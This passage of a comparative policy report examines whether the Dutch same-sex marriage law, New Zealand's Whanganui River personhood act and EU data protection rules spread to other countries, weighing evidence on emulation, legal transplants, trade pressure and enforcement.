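| England and Wales | 2004 | 2013 | 9 |

Denmark created registered partnerships long before the Netherlands did, but opened marriage more than a decade after it. Aloni (2010) argues in *Incrementalism, Civil Unions, and the Possibility of Predicting Legal Recognition* that partnerships can delay marriage, because couples who already have the economic benefits have less reason to campaign, and the public comes to see the remaining difference as a matter of words. Some European gay organisations also preferred partnership, or objected to marriage as an institution. The long gaps between partnership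 and marriage in the Nordic countries fit this argument, although nobody can say how soon Denmark would have opened marriage without partnerships.

Aloni also doubts that the earlier reforms lead naturally to marriage, because decriminalisation and anti-discrimination law require the public to leave gay people alone or treat them fairly, while with same-sex marriage the public is asked to affirm their relationships. On this view, Americans would never see a change to marriage as small, whatever came before it.

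Several countries skipped a step before opening marriage to same-sex couples. Spain opened marriage in 2005 without a national partnership law, although some of its regions registered couples. Portugal did so in 2010, having previously given rights only to couples who lived together. In the United States, the Supreme Court established a right to same-sex marriage in 2015, although Congress had not passed a law against employment discrimination based on sexual orientation. According to Aloni, supporters of the small-change theory had argued that the lack of such a law meant the federal level was not ready for same-sex marriage.

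Other countries have stopped at civil partnerships. Italy created them after losing a case at the European Court of Human Rights in 2015. Hamilton and Sperti (2023), in *Incrementalism revisited*, conclude that incrementalist theory cannot predict when Italy will open marriage to same-sex couples, or whether it ever will. They grouped Italy with Greece and Cyprus as the Western European countries least advanced on same-sex marriage, but Greece legalised it in 2024.

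The standard order is therefore a strong tendency in Europe, but it gives little indication of when reforms happen. The law of small change is harder to test because Waaldijk gives no way to measure how small a reform looks before the vote. If a reform counts as small because it passed, no case could contradict the theory.

### Who came next

Belgium was second in 2003, and Canada and Spain followed in 2005, according to Pew Research Center's *Key facts about same-sex marriage around the world* (2026). Most of the later adopters are in Europe and the Americas. The most recent include Estonia and Greece in 2024, and Liechtenstein and Thailand in 2025.

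Hamilton and Sperti observe that parliaments made most of the decisions in continental Europe, while courts led in North America. Courts and parliament both played a part in Canada. The Supreme Court ruled in 1999 that a law denying same-sex couples the rights of unmarried different-sex couples was discriminatory, and after further judgments, parliament passed a marriage act in 2005. A few countries consulted voters directly. Ireland amended its constitution by referendum in 2015, and Australia's parliament legislated after a national postal survey in 2017. The UK parliament legislated for Northern Ireland in 2019, while the local assembly was not sitting.

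In 2026, same-sex couples can marry in 38 or 39 countries, depending on how one counts Nepal. GZERO Media (2026) counted 38 on 1 June. Nepal's Supreme Court had let same-sex couples register provisionally since 2023, and Pew lists the country under 2024, but these registrations did not carry the full protections of marriage (Samson, 2026, *Nepal becomes 1st country in South Asia to legalize same-sex marriage*). On 18 June 2026, the court made a final ruling and ordered the government to write marriage equality into law (Ellerton, 2026, *Nepal*). The online database Equaldex, in *Same-sex marriage*, lists Nepal under 2026 and counts 39 countries. Human Progress' *1.5 billion people now live in countries with legal gay marriage* (2026) also gives 39, quoting the data site Our World in Data, and adds that four in five people live outside these countries.

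### Did the others follow the Dutch?

The Dutch law came first, but that does not prove GZERO Media's claim that it "spurred" the other 37 countries to follow. Canadian judges, for instance, were applying their own constitution to same-sex couples before the Dutch parliament voted.

Belgium provides the best evidence of direct copying. In 2003 its parliament added a sentence to the civil code that is almost the same as the Dutch one, and the Belgian act also excluded same-sex marriages from the rule that presumes a husband to be the father. The two countries share a border and a language, which made the Dutch text unusually easy to use. In Canada there is evidence of consultation. Waaldijk wrote an affidavit on European partnership and marriage laws in October 2003 for the Canadian justice department, which had requested it while preparing for a Supreme Court hearing on its marriage bill.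 But earlier Canadian judgments are a more likely reason for the bill than foreign experience.

Pressure from European institutions explains the spread of partnerships better than the spread of marriage. In *Vallianatos*, the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Greece for creating a civil union that only different-sex couples could enter. In 2015 it required Italy to give same-sex couples some form of legal recognition, but it has not required any country to let them marry. The legal study *all paths lead to equality* attributes this restraint to subsidiarity, the principle of leaving decisions to national governments where possible. There has been little diplomatic coercion either. The Council on Foreign Relations' *marriage equality global comparisons* reports that international campaigners have concentrated on violence and discrimination, and quotes one who thinks no sensible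 diplomat would press marriage on an unwilling country.

Kollman (2013) used interviews and documents to study 18 western democracies, most of which had passed a national law recognising same-sex couples since 1989, and concluded that international norms and social learning helped bring these laws about. In social learning, officials and activists come to share ideas through repeated informal contact. Kollman and David Paternotte reached a similar conclusion about Germany, Austria, Belgium and Spain in *Regulating intimate relationships in the European polity*. They considered legal harmonisation and the deliberate study of foreign laws, but gave most weight to learning within transnational networks. Contact within these networks can lead to both learning and emulation, since members can exchange evidence as well as ideals.

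In *Supranational cultural norms, domestic value orientations*, Fernández and Lutter (2013) used event history analysis to compare international and domestic influences on when 29 European countries passed their first law on same-sex partnership or marriage between 1988 and 2009. Sixteen of them passed one in that period. To measure international influence, they combined a country's memberships of international organisations with the number of human rights treaties it had ratified. They also measured how secular its values were, its level of human development, the share of cabinet posts held by left-wing parties, and its number of gay and lesbian organisations.

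International ties had the largest estimated effect. Fernández and Lutter write that an increase of one standard deviation made adoption 6.6 times as likely in a given year, though their coefficient implies about ten times. They estimate that human development and secular values each nearly quadrupled the rate, and that left-wing cabinet posts about doubled it. The number of gay and lesbian organisations had no reliable effect once the model included international ties.

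These estimates are imprecise because the full model has six variables and only sixteen adoptions. The reported coefficient and standard error give a 95% confidence interval for international ties of about 1.5 times to about 70 times. Membership of many organisations is also a rough measure of influence, since it does not show that anyone in them discussed same-sex couples. The study counts only each country's first partnership or marriage law, so the Netherlands appears as the fourth adopter, for its 1997 partnership law, and its marriage act is left out. The results are therefore better evidence of who followed Denmark than of who followed the Netherlands. Kollman's work on same-sex unions has a milder form of the same problem, because it covers partnerships and marriages together.

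Changing domestic opinion is the main rival explanation. Hamilton and Sperti cite polls showing consistent support for same-sex marriage in France and Denmark before their parliaments acted. In the United States, Pew found that support rose from 35% in 2001 to 63% in 2023. But opinion can also change because of the law, so simply comparing countries with and without same-sex marriage does not show which came first. Foreign marriages may also have influenced domestic opinion. According to openDemocracy's *20 years of marriage equality* (2021), dozens of foreign newsrooms sent cameras to the first Dutch weddings, which Dutch journalists had not planned to cover.

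There is good evidence that the Dutch example influenced Belgium and suggestive evidence that it influenced Canada. For most later adopters, its influence is hard to separate from that of the many other examples that existed by the time they acted.

### Bans and recognition across borders

The prospect of same-sex marriage also led lawmakers to prohibit it. In 1993 Hawaii's highest court suggested that the state's refusal to marry same-sex couples might be unconstitutional, and other states began passing bans before any American state had performed such a marriage. By 2009, according to The New York Review of Books (2009), 41 states had passed statutes against recognising these marriages and 26 had amended their constitutions. This too was policy diffusion, but the states were responding mainly to American courts, and the bans began to spread before the Dutch act. The Supreme Court overrode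 the bans in 2015. Several states have since used the same tactic against legal personality for AI.

Some Central and Eastern European countries also define marriage in their constitutions as between a man and a woman, so opening marriage to same-sex couples takes more than an ordinary majority in parliament. Such a clause can still allow other forms of recognition. Croatian voters approved one in 2013, and the country's parliament created registered partnerships for same-sex couples the following year.

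Couples who marry abroad and return home put a different kind of pressure on their governments. The Dutch government had expected that other countries would not recognise its same-sex marriages, and for many years they often did not. Italy treated a foreign same-sex marriage as a civil partnership, while Hungary did not give it even that status. In 2018 the EU Court of Justice required Romania to recognise these marriages when deciding whether a spouse could live there.

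On 25 November 2025 the court went further. According to Wikipedia's *Legal status of same-sex marriage*, it required every member state to recognise a same-sex marriage that two EU citizens had lawfully entered into in another member state. The case concerned two Polish men who had married in Berlin, and the court based its decision on their right to move freely within the EU. Member states can still refuse to perform same-sex marriages. Poland therefore has to give effect to a legal category that its parliament has never adopted, which is a limited form of coercion through law.

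### Could anyone have predicted the Dutch lead?

In 1990 an observer who relied on the standard order would probably have predicted that Denmark would open marriage first, because it had the only partnership law and had banned discrimination before the Netherlands did. An observer who looked at secular values and tolerance would have considered several northern European countries, including the Netherlands, but would have had no clear reason to put the Netherlands first.

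A governing coalition that was hard to foresee in 1990 set the Netherlands apart. Christian Democrats had sat in every Dutch government for eighty years, and the parties that replaced them disagreed about the economy but agreed easily on family law. Belgium supports the idea that the Christian Democrats' absence mattered. Its own Christian Democrats left government in 1999, for the first time in about forty years, and its parliament opened marriage to same-sex couples four years later. Two neighbouring countries are a small sample, but the pattern fits the effect of cabinet composition that Fernández and Lutter found.

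Predicting that the Netherlands would be first became much easier as the reform approached. By January 1998, Dutch law left few legal differences between partnership and marriage, and the lower house had already voted for opening marriage to same-sex couples. That August, the governing parties promised a bill. Someone following Dutch politics could then have predicted that the Netherlands would probably be first, more than two years before the act passed. General facts about Dutch society would only have identified the country as one of several likely candidates.

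## Did New Zealand's law on the Whanganui River start a worldwide trend?

Governments had been giving legal rights to nature for about ten years when New Zealand's parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person in March 2017. Legal personality for a river, forest or other natural feature is called environmental personhood. New Zealand can look like the country that started the trend because an Indian court gave two rivers the same status within a week, and Bangladesh and Spain later did something similar. New Zealand's main contribution was a design in which appointed guardians speak for one particular place.

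### What the Act does

The New Zealand Parliament's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* treats the river and its tributaries, from the mountains to the sea, as a single living whole called Te Awa Tupua. It gives Te Awa Tupua all the rights, powers, duties and liabilities of a legal person, much as company law does for a company. Two people hold the office of Te Pou Tupua, which acts in the river's name. The iwi (Māori tribes) with interests in the river nominate one, and a government minister nominates the other. Dame Tariana Turia and Turama Hawira took up the office in 2017, and the Whanganui Chronicle reported that they would represent neither the Crown (the state) nor the iwi.

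The river also owns property. The Act transferred most of the Crown's parts of the riverbed to Te Awa Tupua, and nobody can sell or mortgage them. It did not transfer the water. A farmer or power company does not need Te Pou Tupua's consent to take, dam or discharge into the water, though using the riverbed may require it. An authority considering a water permit can treat Te Pou Tupua as an affected party. Existing permits and private property rights continue.

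Officials have new duties when their decisions affect the river. Under some statutes they must "recognise and provide for" its status and values, while under others they need only have "particular regard" to them. Any written decision must state how they did this. They keep their discretion, though the Act allows them to treat the river's status as the deciding factor. A separate group of up to 17 members draws up a strategy for the river. It includes representatives of iwi, councils, environmentalists, tourism, farming and the power company Genesis Energy.

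The settlement provided NZ$80 million in redress, NZ$1 million for the legal framework and NZ$30 million for a fund to improve the river's health, according to Environment Guide's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act*. Te Pou Tupua administers the fund, and applicants compete for the Crown's contribution.

Most of the money was redress because the Act's main purpose was to settle a Māori grievance. Whanganui iwi had long brought claims over the river under the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between the British Crown and Māori chiefs. The Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates such claims, reported on the river in 1999, and the Crown and the iwi signed a deed of settlement in August 2014. The Act records the Crown's apology and settles claims about the Crown's conduct before 21 September 1992. Making the river a legal person also meant the two sides did not have to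 agree on which of them owned it.

New Zealand had used this solution once before, in 2014, when parliament made Te Urewera a legal person. Te Urewera is a forested former national park of 821 square miles and the homeland of the Tūhoe people. It holds title to itself, and a board represents it (barnoldlaw, *Whanganui Personhood*, 2017). Community Law's *Legal personality for maunga, awa and other natural features of the land* calls the 2014 law the first in any country to give legal personality to a natural feature. In January 2025 parliament did the same for Taranaki Maunga, a volcano, also as part of a settlement with local iwi.

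### Who was first?

The news report *New Zealand river recognised as 'legal person'* (2017) described the Whanganui law as a likely world first, and Kelly (2020) writes that it was the first to extend legal personhood to a river. Whether these claims are right depends on which legal category they refer to.

Laws on the rights of nature give nature, often as a whole, rights such as the right to exist, to maintain its natural cycles and to be restored after damage. The Navajo Nation wrote the rights of animals and plants into its code in 2002, as Kauffman (2024) points out in *Global Patterns and Trends in Rights of Nature Legal Provisions*, although Tamaqua Borough in Pennsylvania usually gets credit for the first such law, a 2006 ordinance. In 2008 Ecuador became the first country to recognise rights of nature in its constitution, and Bolivia passed a statute in 2010. An Ecuadorian court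 had upheld the rights of a particular river, the Vilcabamba, years before the Whanganui Act.

Legal personality for one named place is a different category, and it need not include any special ecological rights. Te Awa Tupua, for example, has the same general capacities as other legal persons. The main practical difference is who speaks for nature. In Ecuador anyone may sue on nature's behalf, but no one is required to. Kauffman observes that people therefore tend to sue only once damage has happened or is about to, and that suing is expensive. A named river, by contrast, can have permanent guardians with a duty to look after it.

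New Zealand was first in this narrower category because of Te Urewera. But Colombia has an earlier claim for rivers, because its Constitutional Court recognised the Atrato River as a subject of rights on 10 November 2016, four months before the Whanganui Act. Kauffman and Martin (2019), in *How Courts Are Developing River Rights Jurisprudence*, treat this as legal personality. If they are right, the Atrato became a legal person before the Whanganui, which was the first river to become one by statute.

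| Place | Date | Created by | What has rights or personality | Who speaks for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ecuador | 2008 | Constitution | Nature as a whole | Anyone |
| Te Urewera, New Zealand | 2014 | Parliament | A former national park | A board |
| Atrato, Colombia | November 2016 | Constitutional Court | A river | Guardians from government and local communities |
| Whanganui, New Zealand | March 2017 | Parliament | A river | Two people, nominated by iwi and the Crown |
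| Ganges and Yamuna, India | March 2017 | Uttarakhand High Court | Two rivers and their tributaries | Three officials |
| Turag, Bangladesh | 2019 | Supreme Court | A river, then all rivers | A government commission |
| Mar Menor, Spain | 2022 | Parliament | A lagoon | Committees of officials, residents and scientists; anyone may sue |

### What other countries copied

Campaigners were spreading the idea of rights for nature before New Zealand acted. The Community Environmental Legal Defense Fund (CELDF), an American organisation, helped draft the Tamaqua ordinance. Its founder, Thomas Linzey, spoke about the ordinance in 2006 at Bioneers, an environmental conference. A speaker in Bioneers' *Advancing the Legal Rights of Nature in a Time of Environmental Crisis* recalls being inspired by CELDF's training handbook while the Pachamama Alliance, a charity, was working with indigenous peoples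 in Ecuador. Ecuador's constituent assembly, which was then writing a new constitution, invited CELDF to advise on rights of nature. Back in the United States, defenders of a Pennsylvania ordinance later cited Ecuador's constitution in court.

Colombia's judges drew on both Ecuador and New Zealand. The Atrato judgment refers to rights of nature in Ecuador, Bolivia and New Zealand, and Kauffman and Martin find that its guardianship arrangements closely follow New Zealand's. The court created a guardian body with members from the state and civil society, reorganised government agencies and set up a commission to oversee the work. The Whanganui bill was still before New Zealand's parliament when the court ruled, so the court could have borrowed from the bill, the 2014 deed or the Te Urewera Act, but not from the Whanganui Act.

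The wording of an Indian judgment is evidence that its judges borrowed from New Zealand's law. The Uttarakhand High Court declared the Ganges and Yamuna legal persons on 20 March 2017, five days after New Zealand's parliament passed the Whanganui bill. The case had begun as a dispute about illegal building on government land (Narain, *Indian Court Recognizes Rivers as Legal Entities*, 2017). The New Zealand Act describes the Whanganui as a source of "spiritual and physical sustenance" that supports life, natural resources and the health and well-being of its communities. The Indian judgment, reproduced in Law Web's *Whether Ganga and Yamuna Rivers are juristic person?* (2017), attributes "physical and spiritual sustenance" to the two rivers, followed by much the same list. The judges also appointed three officials as the rivers' "human face", the Act's phrase for Te Pou Tupua. Dialogue Earth's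 *Can rivers be legal entities* also points out the similarity.

The precedents the judges quoted at length concern Hindu idols, which Indian courts treat as legal persons that own property through a human manager. Kauffman and Martin report that the court also cited New Zealand's law as precedent. The court seems to have taken its description of the rivers and its idea of guardians from New Zealand, and its reason for calling the rivers persons from Indian law. On 30 March the same court extended legal personality to glaciers, lakes, forests and air, according to Dialogue Earth's *Indian regional court gives rights to nature*.

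Two of the three guardians were officers of the state of Uttarakhand, and the state appealed. Media Vigil's *Misreporting on rivers juristic, legal persons and living entities* (2017) records that the Supreme Court suspended the Ganges and Yamuna ruling on 7 July 2017. Other Indian judges have continued to use the idea. In July 2026, according to the Eco Jurisprudence Monitor's *Initiative Index*, the Madras High Court recognised the Thamirabarani River as a person, reasoning that "She is a deity". That reasoning follows the older Indian law on idols and does not depend on New Zealand's example.

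The Bangladesh Supreme Court's ruling on the Turag River came two years after Uttarakhand's. It put a government commission in charge, which is closer to the Indian arrangement than to New Zealand's partnership with Māori. This makes India a likely model, as do the rivers and common-law tradition it shares with Bangladesh. But these similarities are only indirect evidence of copying.

Spain's law came from a citizens' petition. The Mar Menor, a large saltwater lagoon in the southeast, was severely polluted, and Teresa Vicente, a law professor in Murcia, led a campaign that collected more than 600,000 signatures. The 2022 law combines features of both categories. The lagoon has legal personality and permanent guardians, as the Whanganui does, but it also has specific ecological rights that anyone may defend in court, as nature does in Ecuador. This combination suggests the drafters drew on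 more than one source. Spain's Constitutional Court upheld the law in 2024.

Emulation explains these cases better than outside pressure or learning from results. The judges faced polluted rivers and governments that had failed to act, and New Zealand offered a respectable model they could use immediately. None of these countries was under pressure from trading partners or a higher authority to follow New Zealand, and Colombia and India could not have learned from the Whanganui Act's results because it had not yet produced any.

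### Why the models differ

Kauffman and Martin (2018), in *Constructing Rights of Nature Norms in the US, Ecuador, and New Zealand*, compare these laws by scope and strength. They argue that international networks carried common ideas to all three countries, but that the details of each law came from the local dispute that produced it. In New Zealand, the dispute was between the Crown and iwi, so each side nominates one guardian. Ecuador was rewriting its constitution, and its assembly included indigenous members who wanted the document to protect nature in general. In the United States, partisan deadlock in Congress and state legislatures led campaigners to seek local ordinances, often through ballot initiatives.

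In their 2019 article, Kauffman and Martin add that judges had to fit the idea into existing law, and that the doctrine they chose affected the result. Colombia's court relied on the connection between communities' cultures and their environment, which gave those communities a natural claim to be guardians. The Uttarakhand court invoked the state's power to protect those who cannot protect themselves, which made officials the logical choice. Kauffman and Martin think the ruling was harder to carry out because it included no one from civil society and because the agencies managing the rivers were not reformed. The judges used similar words but attached them to different institutions, as Legrand's criticism of legal transplants would predict.

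### How large is the trend?

Kauffman's figures come from the Eco Jurisprudence Monitor, a database he helped create. By August 2023 it contained 353 rights-of-nature initiatives from 31 countries and international bodies, including failed and pending proposals. Lawmakers or courts had decided 297 of them and approved 229 (77% of those decided).

Of the 353 initiatives in the database, 155 were recorded by the end of 2016, before the Whanganui Act. The United States and Ecuador account for more than half of the 353, with 138 and 65 respectively, and both began recognising rights of nature before New Zealand did. The number of new initiatives per year rose from 13 in 2016 to 41 in 2019. New Zealand's law may have contributed to this, but so may the Colombian and Indian rulings, and the total had already more than doubled between 2011 and 2016.

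The share of initiatives that concern a specific ecosystem or species has risen steadily, and in recent years these have been the majority. This shift towards named places is a better sign of New Zealand's influence. Kauffman suspects campaigners have learned that people support a river they know more readily than nature in the abstract. They could have learned this from the Whanganui or from their own campaigns.

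The Eco Jurisprudence Monitor has since counted 599 initiatives in 56 countries. This total covers all nature-centred law, including customary protection of sacred forests and bans on ecocide (severe destruction of the environment), so it is not comparable with the earlier 353.

### Has it changed anything?

The best evidence that these laws affect decisions comes from Ecuador. Kauffman reports that its courts have enforced rights of nature through fines, the cancellation of mining concessions, orders to pay for restoration and criminal prosecutions. In August 2026 a lower court found that mining in the Ortega River basin had violated these rights. But the rights are constitutional and cover the whole country, so their success in court doesn't show that legal personality for a single river would work as well.

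The first tests of the Whanganui Act were modest. According to the NZ Herald, Te Pou Tupua had to consider the removal of powerlines across the river and a change to the permit for a cycle bridge. In Spain, the Mar Menor lagoon appeared as both a victim and a private prosecutor in a criminal trial over farm pollution in May 2026. That role depends on the lagoon's legal personality, but it does not guarantee a conviction or cleaner water.

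Comparing rivers with and without legal personality would also be an unreliable way to show that the status improves a river's condition. The Colombian and Indian courts acted because their rivers were under serious threat, so those rivers might remain dirtier than others even if the rulings helped.

One objection is that the new status is largely symbolic. The river's guardians cannot veto the use of its water, which is an important limit. But officials must now take account of the river's status and explain how they did so, and its representatives have a recognised role in decisions. Many Māori also had reasons to want the Act that had little to do with pollution. It contains a formal apology and recognises their relationship with the river, which would matter even if the water never became cleaner.

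*Where Nature's Rights Go Wrong* raises another objection, questioning whether nature's rights are defined clearly enough to transform environmental protection. Ecuador's Constitutional Court has partly answered this by setting criteria for when someone has violated an ecosystem's rights and by requiring precaution where the science is uncertain. Applying these rules still requires people to judge how much damage is acceptable, as ordinary environmental law does.

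Enforcement is a more serious problem. CELDF's *State of Rights of Nature Report* argues that enforcing these laws would threaten the powerful people and institutions that profit from using nature. American opponents have had a simpler way to block the laws, which is to argue that higher-level law preempts them. By 2023 courts had overturned twelve rights-of-nature initiatives worldwide, ten of them in the United States, and no American court had upheld a rights-of-nature law against a preemption challenge. Kauffman notes that campaigners have responded by trying to amend state constitutions, which state legislatures cannot override with ordinary laws. Some legislatures, however, have passed statutes that bar legal personality for both natural features and AI systems.

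## How did European data protection law spread beyond Europe?

Colombia and India gave rights to rivers without pressure from trading partners. Countries do face such pressure to adopt data protection law, because the EU restricts transfers of personal data to places whose laws it considers too weak. By March 2025, 172 countries had a data privacy law (Greenleaf, *172 Countries with Data Privacy Laws*, 2025), and many of these laws draw on European ones. But the EU did not invent data protection law, and access to the EU market explains only part of its spread.

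### From Hesse to the GDPR

The German state of Hesse passed the world's first data privacy law on 7 October 1970. Its government had begun collecting data on a large scale for economic and social planning, and a 1969 law authorised a shared computer system for state and local records. *National Data Protection Laws before 1980* (2019) describes worries that such systems would leave citizens without privacy and let the executive know far more than the parliament that was supposed to check it.

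Sweden passed the first national data protection law in May 1973, and France followed in January 1978. *The Data Act 1973* (1996), an English translation of the Swedish act as amended up to 1989, sets out the new category's terms. Information about an individual is "personal data", and the individual is a "person registered". Anyone who has a computer file of such data at their disposal and uses it for their own purposes is its "responsible keeper" and needs permission to set up the file. EU law now calls the person registered a data subject and the keeper a controller.

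Hesse and Sweden may have acted independently, since governments in many countries were computerising their records at the time. International organisations then turned the idea into common rules. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, issued non-binding privacy guidelines in 1980. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a binding treaty, Convention 108, for signature in 1981. Greenleaf (2018), in *Convention 108 and Convention 108+*, finds nine elements common to the guidelines and the 1981 treaty, and uses them to define a data privacy law.

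The EU acted only in 1995, when its Data Protection Directive required member states to bring their laws up to a common standard. In *Building Transnational Civil Liberties*, Newman (2008) concluded that national data protection authorities drove the Directive, rather than bargaining between governments or a need created by cooperation in other fields, as two standard theories of European integration would suggest. Several countries had set up these authorities in the 1970s, and they had expertise, legal powers and close contacts with one another. They threatened to block transfers of data to member states with weaker protection. Companies lobbied hard against the Directive, but blocked transfers would have disrupted European integration. The EU later used access to data in much the same way to press countries outside Europe to adopt data protection law.

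The Directive contained ten principles that the OECD Guidelines and Convention 108 lacked. In 2016 the EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to replace it. The GDPR took effect on 25 May 2018 and applies directly in every member state. It added rights such as data portability, which lets people take their data from one service to another. It also allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

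### How adequacy works

A company in the EU may send personal data abroad only if the data will stay protected. It can arrange that protection itself, for example by having the recipient sign a contract with approved safeguards. It does not need to if the EU has issued an adequacy decision, a finding that the destination country protects personal data well enough for data to flow there freely.

The European Commission's *Adequacy decisions* explains how the EU approves another country for data transfers. The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a decision. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, gives an opinion, and representatives of the member states must approve the decision before the Commission adopts it. Data can then move to that country as it does within the EU. The Commission reviews its decisions periodically and can withdraw them.

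The foreign system must offer protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, though the EU's Court of Justice has held that it need not be identical. The Commission looks at the rules for businesses, how well regulators and courts enforce them, and how far the country's police and intelligence agencies can obtain the data.

Japan shows how a country qualifies. Its Supreme Court recognised a constitutional right to privacy in 1969, and its parliament passed a data protection act in 2003. A 2015 reform brought the law closer to Europe's by creating an independent regulator and enforceable individual rights. Some gaps remained, and in June 2018 the regulator filled them with Supplementary Rules that applied only to data from the EU. Among other things, these rules widened the class of sensitive data and tightened the conditions for sending data on to a third country. The European Commission's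 *Adequate protection of personal data by Japan* (2019) notes that Japanese companies would have to identify European data throughout its life, for instance by tagging it or keeping it in a separate database. The Commission adopted the decision in January 2019, and Japan adopted an equivalent one for transfers to the EU.

Japan then extended some of these protections to everyone. Amendments passed in 2020 and 2021 moved the rules on short-term data and on consent to foreign transfers into the general law, according to the European Commission's *First review of the functioning of the adequacy decision for Japan* (2023). This suggests that a special arrangement for foreign data can lead to wider reform, perhaps because running two sets of rules is awkward. But the Commission was assessing its own policy, and its report does not establish whether Japan would have made the changes anyway.

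The United States obtained access to European personal data for its companies without passing a general privacy law. *Global Data Privacy* (Schwartz, 2019) describes two agreements under which American companies could voluntarily follow European standards. The Court of Justice struck down both, in 2015 and 2020, and a third has been in place since 2023. Schwartz concludes that the EU bargains with its partners more than it dictates to them. The American case also suggests that a partner with a large economy can get better terms.

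### How many countries, and how similar are their laws?

Greenleaf's count of countries with data privacy laws rose from 120 in early 2017 to 145 at the start of 2021 and 172 in March 2025. An average of 3.3 countries a year have adopted such laws since 1973, rising to 5.4 a year since 2020. Since 2014, most of these laws have been outside Europe. The total depends on what one counts. Simpson, in *Notes on the updated Global Privacy Law and DPA Directory*, reports data protection frameworks in 179 of 240 jurisdictions, covering about 80% of the world's population.

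By 2017, 120 countries already had data protection laws. The GDPR had not yet taken effect, so it can explain only later adoptions and revisions, although a few lawmakers may have worked from its drafts. The Directive, which had its own adequacy rule, had been in place for two decades. Fewer countries now remain without a law, and Greenleaf (2025), in *Global data privacy laws 2025*, judges that revisions of existing laws have become more important than first laws.

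Greenleaf measured how closely these laws follow the European model by checking them for the Directive's ten additional principles. In 2018 the 75 laws outside Europe contained at least seven of the ten on average. Those of the 20 largest economies in this group contained six, which suggests that governments of larger economies felt freer to depart from the model. Greenleaf also checked about 30 laws outside Europe for newer features, most of them associated with the GDPR.

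| Feature | Laws that had it in 2018 |
|---|---|
| Regulator can make binding decisions and impose fines | 20 |
| Right to object to the use of one's data | 17 |
| Duty to report serious data breaches to the regulator | 15 |
| Stronger rules on consent | 11 |
| Extra protection for biometric or genetic data | 11 |
| Compulsory data protection officers for some organisations | 10 |
| Direct liability for companies that process data on others' behalf | 9 |
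| Compulsory impact assessments for risky processing | 4 |
| Duty to demonstrate compliance | 3 |

Lawmakers had adopted the GDPR's powers and rights more readily than its paperwork requirements. The table probably overstates the GDPR's own influence, because the right to object was already in the Directive and American states required companies to report data breaches before the EU did.

### Did companies give everyone European rights?

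Bradford predicts that global companies will apply the GDPR everywhere if separating European users' data costs too much, which she calls the de facto Brussels effect. In May 2018 Microsoft promised the GDPR's main rights to its customers worldwide. Boshe and Goberna Caride, in *Is the Brussels Effect Creating a New Legal Order in Africa*, repeat Bradford's examples of Google, Apple, Airbnb, Uber and Netflix, which changed their global privacy policies. By contrast, shortly before the GDPR took effect, Facebook moved the contracts of about 1.5 billion users outside Europe from its Irish company to its American one, which made it harder for those users to rely on European law.

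Examples like these cannot show what most companies did. Mahieu, van Hoboken and colleagues (2021) compared how well companies answered requests from EU and Canadian residents for copies of their own data. Compliance improved after the GDPR for Canadians too, although the GDPR does not formally protect them. Frankenreiter found little sign in the privacy policies of American online services that they extended European protections to American users, and notes that evidence for cost-driven effects of this kind is scarce.

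The two results are compatible. A company that has built a system for answering European requests can use it for Canadians at little extra cost, but promising Americans the same legal rights would expose it to new claims and might limit how it earns money from their data. The de facto effect therefore seems real for some procedures but weak for what many companies promise.

### Why did other governments adopt these laws?

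Trade pressure is the most common explanation, and some cases fit it well. Mauritius revised its 2004 act partly to comply with the GDPR. In Kenya, a party to a 2018 court case argued that the country's businesses were exposed because they had to meet the GDPR when handling European data. In 2019, Kenya passed an act that closely resembles the GDPR. In November 2026, Kenya and the EU concluded talks begun in 2024 on a mutual adequacy arrangement, which would be the first of its kind in Africa. Capital FM's *Kenya, EU move closer to landmark data protection agreement* (2026) reports that Kenya expects the arrangement to attract investment in digital services and outsourcing.

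This combines two of the mechanisms, coercion and competition. The EU controls access to its data, and governments that want outsourcing work try to get it before their rivals do. Duball, in *Brazil, EU finalize adequacy agreement*, describes Brazil's adequacy decision of January 2026 as part of a broader free trade partnership between the EU and Latin American countries.

The EU has recognised the data protection of 16 countries and territories, including Brazil, as adequate. Only nine of these are outside Europe, whereas 75 non-European countries already had data privacy laws in 2018. The prospect of an adequacy decision is therefore unlikely to explain most adoptions by itself, though some countries without one may have hoped for it or wanted to reassure European customers. According to ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), a critical account by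 an American think tank, the EU also encouraged countries seeking access to its market to join Convention 108 as a step towards GDPR-style rules.

Colonial and legal ties also seem to matter. Greenleaf lists 16 countries whose laws included the right to object in 2018, and 14 of them are former French or Portuguese colonies. His table lists 13 other countries, including Australia, Japan and India, that lacked this right. Lawyers trained in a European legal tradition can easily use a European statute, particularly one in their own language. But 13 of the 14 former colonies are in Africa and several are neighbours, so they may have copied each other instead.

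Part of the demand for data protection law in Latin America was domestic. Guatemala, Nicaragua and Brazil put a right called habeas data into their constitutions between 1985 and 1988, years before the Directive. It lets people see the data that others hold about them and have it corrected or deleted. Boshe and Goberna Caride trace the right to abuses under military regimes, when families needed official records to search for relatives who had disappeared. Latin American countries later adopted European-style statutes.

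Schwartz gives more weight to emulation. He argues that Europe's view of privacy as a fundamental right came to appeal to people elsewhere, and that the EU's approach was easy to borrow because a single law covered both government and business. Nigeria went unusually far, which a concern for exports alone would not easily explain. Its data protection framework treats the GDPR and judges' interpretations of it as persuasive wherever Nigeria's own rules are silent.

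No single mechanism explains all these cases. The evidence for trade pressure is strongest where a government negotiated with the EU and changed particular rules, as Japan did, and much weaker where a country adopted a similar law without seeking an EU adequacy decision.

### Copied text and enforcement

A statute modelled on the GDPR protects people only if someone enforces it. Of the 128 countries with data protection laws in November 2018, Greenleaf lists eight whose laws provided for no data protection authority and nine that had yet to appoint one. Some of the nine, including Brazil, had not appointed one because they had only just passed their laws.

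Even a well-funded regulator may do little to enforce rules borrowed from abroad. By the time of the Commission's 2023 review, Japan's regulator had received no complaints under the Supplementary Rules and had opened no investigations into possible breaches. Companies may have complied fully, but Europeans may also not have known how to complain, since the web page for the enquiry line described it as available only in Japanese. The Commission recommended random checks of compliance.

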